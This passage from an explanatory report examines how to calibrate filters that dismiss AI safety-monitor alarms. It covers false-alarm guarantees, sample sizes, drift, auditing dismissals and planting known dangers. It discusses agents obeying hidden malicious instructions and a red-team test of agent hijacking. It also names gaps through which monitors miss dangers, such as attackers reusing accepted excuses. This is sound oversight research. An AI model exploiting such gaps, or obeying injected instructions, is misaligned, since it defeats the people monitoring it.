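With 100 real alarms in the test and a limit of 10%, the filter can dismiss at most nine of them. For a limit of 1%, the company needs at least 99 real alarms, and the filter can't dismiss any. Real alarms are often scarce, so collecting enough of them may be the hardest part.

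The guarantee is an average. If many companies calibrated their filters this way, each with its own sample, their filters would on average dismiss no more than the chosen share of real alarms, but an individual company could be unlucky and exceed it. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the error rate below the limit with, say, 95% confidence. It needs more cases or a more cautious threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest number of cases that can support a claim of this kind with no errors among them:

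cases needed = log(0.05) / log(1 − limit).

That comes to 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%.

The method controls one kind of error but not the other. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the CRC Monitor research, reports the share of bad outputs the monitor caught when Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms to 20%.

| Outputs | Bad outputs caught |
|---|---|
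| Mathematics by Mistral-7B | about 80% |
| Mathematics by Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 75% |
| Harmful text (FineHarm) | about 99.5% |
| Conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers | 32% |

At the same limit, the catch rate was almost 100% in one test and under a third in another. Schirmer and colleagues trace the gap between the last two rows to the scoring model, which was trained on exactly this task for FineHarm but not for the conversations. Calibration can set a threshold well, but it can't make the model better at distinguishing harmful text from harmless text.

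### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and future cases are as alike as if they had been randomly split from a single pool. A new model, a new group of users or a new kind of task can break this assumption.

Gao found that a false-alarm limit set using one group of tasks can fail on another. The monitors in the study try to predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Gao used 100 safe tasks to set three of the monitors to raise false alarms on at most 10% of tasks, but their false-alarm rates on different tasks were between 18.7% and 20.0%. For one monitor, Gao calculated that a result this bad would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the two sets of tasks were alike, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

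Gao also found that a monitor with a good overall score can still perform poorly at a strict threshold. One monitor ranked a dangerous run above a harmless one 92% of the time, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the hidden instructions.

A company also has to decide whether a case is a single action or a whole task. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per action would raise at least one false alarm on 40% of harmless ten-action tasks if the errors were independent. A limit calibrated on single actions therefore doesn't hold for whole tasks.

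Attackers are a worse problem than drift because they can repeat any excuse the filter accepts, even one that was rarely false in the calibration set. Gao leaves such adaptive attacks as an open question, and Schirmer and colleagues note that their monitor is only as resistant to attack as the model that scores the outputs.

A company can recalibrate whenever the agent, the filter or the users change, but only after someone notices the change. The company can also decline to set a threshold without enough evidence. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 safe cases were available for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports this as a refusal to set a threshold, not as a false-alarm rate of zero.

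### Auditing what the filter dismissed

Calibration predicts how many real alarms the filter will dismiss. The most direct way to check how many it has dismissed is to read a random sample of dismissed alarms, but the numbers are discouraging.

In the example, 9.5 of about 9,000 dismissed alarms are real (roughly 0.1%). With this share in place of the limit, Gao's formula gives about 2,800 as the number of dismissed alarms someone has to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one real one. Within a single batch of 9,000, about 2,400 would be enough, because each alarm read leaves fewer to search. A more practical sample of 300 would find a real alarm only about 27% of the time.

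The smaller audit would therefore usually find no mistakes in its 300 dismissals. By the same formula, that result is compatible with mistakes in up to 1% of dismissals, or 90 real alarms among the 9,000. Only 95 real alarms reach the filter in this example, so the audit could not rule out that the filter was dismissing almost all of them.

These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every real alarm they read. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed 30% of cancers in breast screening, and real alarms are far rarer among the dismissals than cancers are in screening. An auditor who missed 30% of real alarms would have to read about 4,000 dismissals for a 95% chance of finding one.

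A company can do better by reading more of the dismissals that are most likely to be mistakes. If it could rank dismissals so that half of the wrongful ones fell in the top tenth, an auditor reading at random within that tenth would need to read fewer than 600 for the same 95% chance. This depends on a good ranking, and Yan and colleagues found monitors' own scores no better than chance at a similar task. An auditor who reads only the top of a bad ranking may never see the filter's worst mistakes, so part of the sample should still be drawn at random from all dismissals.

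If a missed danger is discovered later, the company can also trace it back to the decision to dismiss it, as screening programmes do using cancer registries.

### Planting known dangers

A company can test the filter by planting cases that it knows to be dangerous. It lets the monitor raise alarms on them and counts how many of those alarms the filter dismisses. If the filter dismisses 10% of real alarms, as in the example, 29 planted alarms give a 95% chance that it dismisses at least one. A random audit would need 2,800 dismissals to have the same chance of finding a real alarm, and someone would have to read them. Nobody has to read the planted alarms, because the company already knows they are real.

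The company can also plant alarms to measure how often the filter dismisses them. If it dismisses ten of 100, its true dismissal rate for similar cases is probably between 5% and 18%. The company can rerun the same set after each update, and add some of the cases to the auditors' pile without telling them to see how many they miss.

The planted cases must not do any damage. In the study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic changed only the text of the permission request, so nothing dangerous would run if a tester approved it.

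The main weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of danger they have thought of. Suppose one kind makes up a fifth of real alarms, and the filter dismisses half of those but none of the others. The filter then loses 10% of real alarms, but a test that doesn't plant that kind will show no losses. Similarly, a test of Codex's permission checker that used only synthetic overeager actions would not have shown how badly the checker handled ambiguous requests.

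Planted cases can also be harder than real ones. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate from Apollo Research's synthetic attacks isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because those attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Repeating a planted case adds less information than planting a new one. Anthropic commissioned a test in which attackers tried to hijack agents through hidden instructions. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. The true success rate for similar attacks would be at most about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, but the limit is closer to 4% if every run of a scenario tends to end the same way.

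Random audits complement planted cases, which measure only how the filter handles known dangers. An audit is one of the few ways to discover an unknown danger, and when an audit or a complaint reveals one, the company can add similar cases to the planted set.

### Whether the safeguards bring the work back

A dismissal role is meant to save people work, but most of these safeguards add some of that work back. A critic could reasonably ask how much the role still saves.

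The example gives a rough answer. The filter cuts the queue from 10,085 alarms to 1,085. Suppose 5% of alarms are in categories the filter may not dismiss, the filter fails to answer on 1%, and someone audits 300 dismissals.

| | Alarms people read |
|---|---|
| Alarms the filter keeps | 1,085 |
| Exempt categories | 450 |
| Filter failures | 90 |
| Random audit | 300 |
| Total | 1,925 |

People would still read only about a fifth of the original alarms. However, the exempt categories and failures lower the urgent queue's precision from 7.9% to about 5.3%, so reviewers may trust it somewhat less. Planted cases and evidence checks add little to the total because software can do most of that work.

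The saving shrinks quickly if the company wants more certainty. An audit of 2,800 dismissals would raise the total to about 4,400, or 44% of the original queue. Audits are easier to handle than alarms because they aren't urgent and different people can do them at a quiet time, but they still take work. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, found that replacing alarms with regular reviews of patients' readings reduced immediate alerts but shifted responsibility to nurses' scheduled checks and record-keeping.

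The objection is strongest where every missed danger would do serious harm. If most alarms belong to categories that the filter may not dismiss, or if each dismissal needs a second person's approval, people go back to reading nearly every alarm. Those pipelines would gain more from a monitor that is better at telling real dangers from false alarms, or from more reviewers. The safeguards are practical where the serious dangers fall into a few recognisable categories and most false alarms fall outside them.
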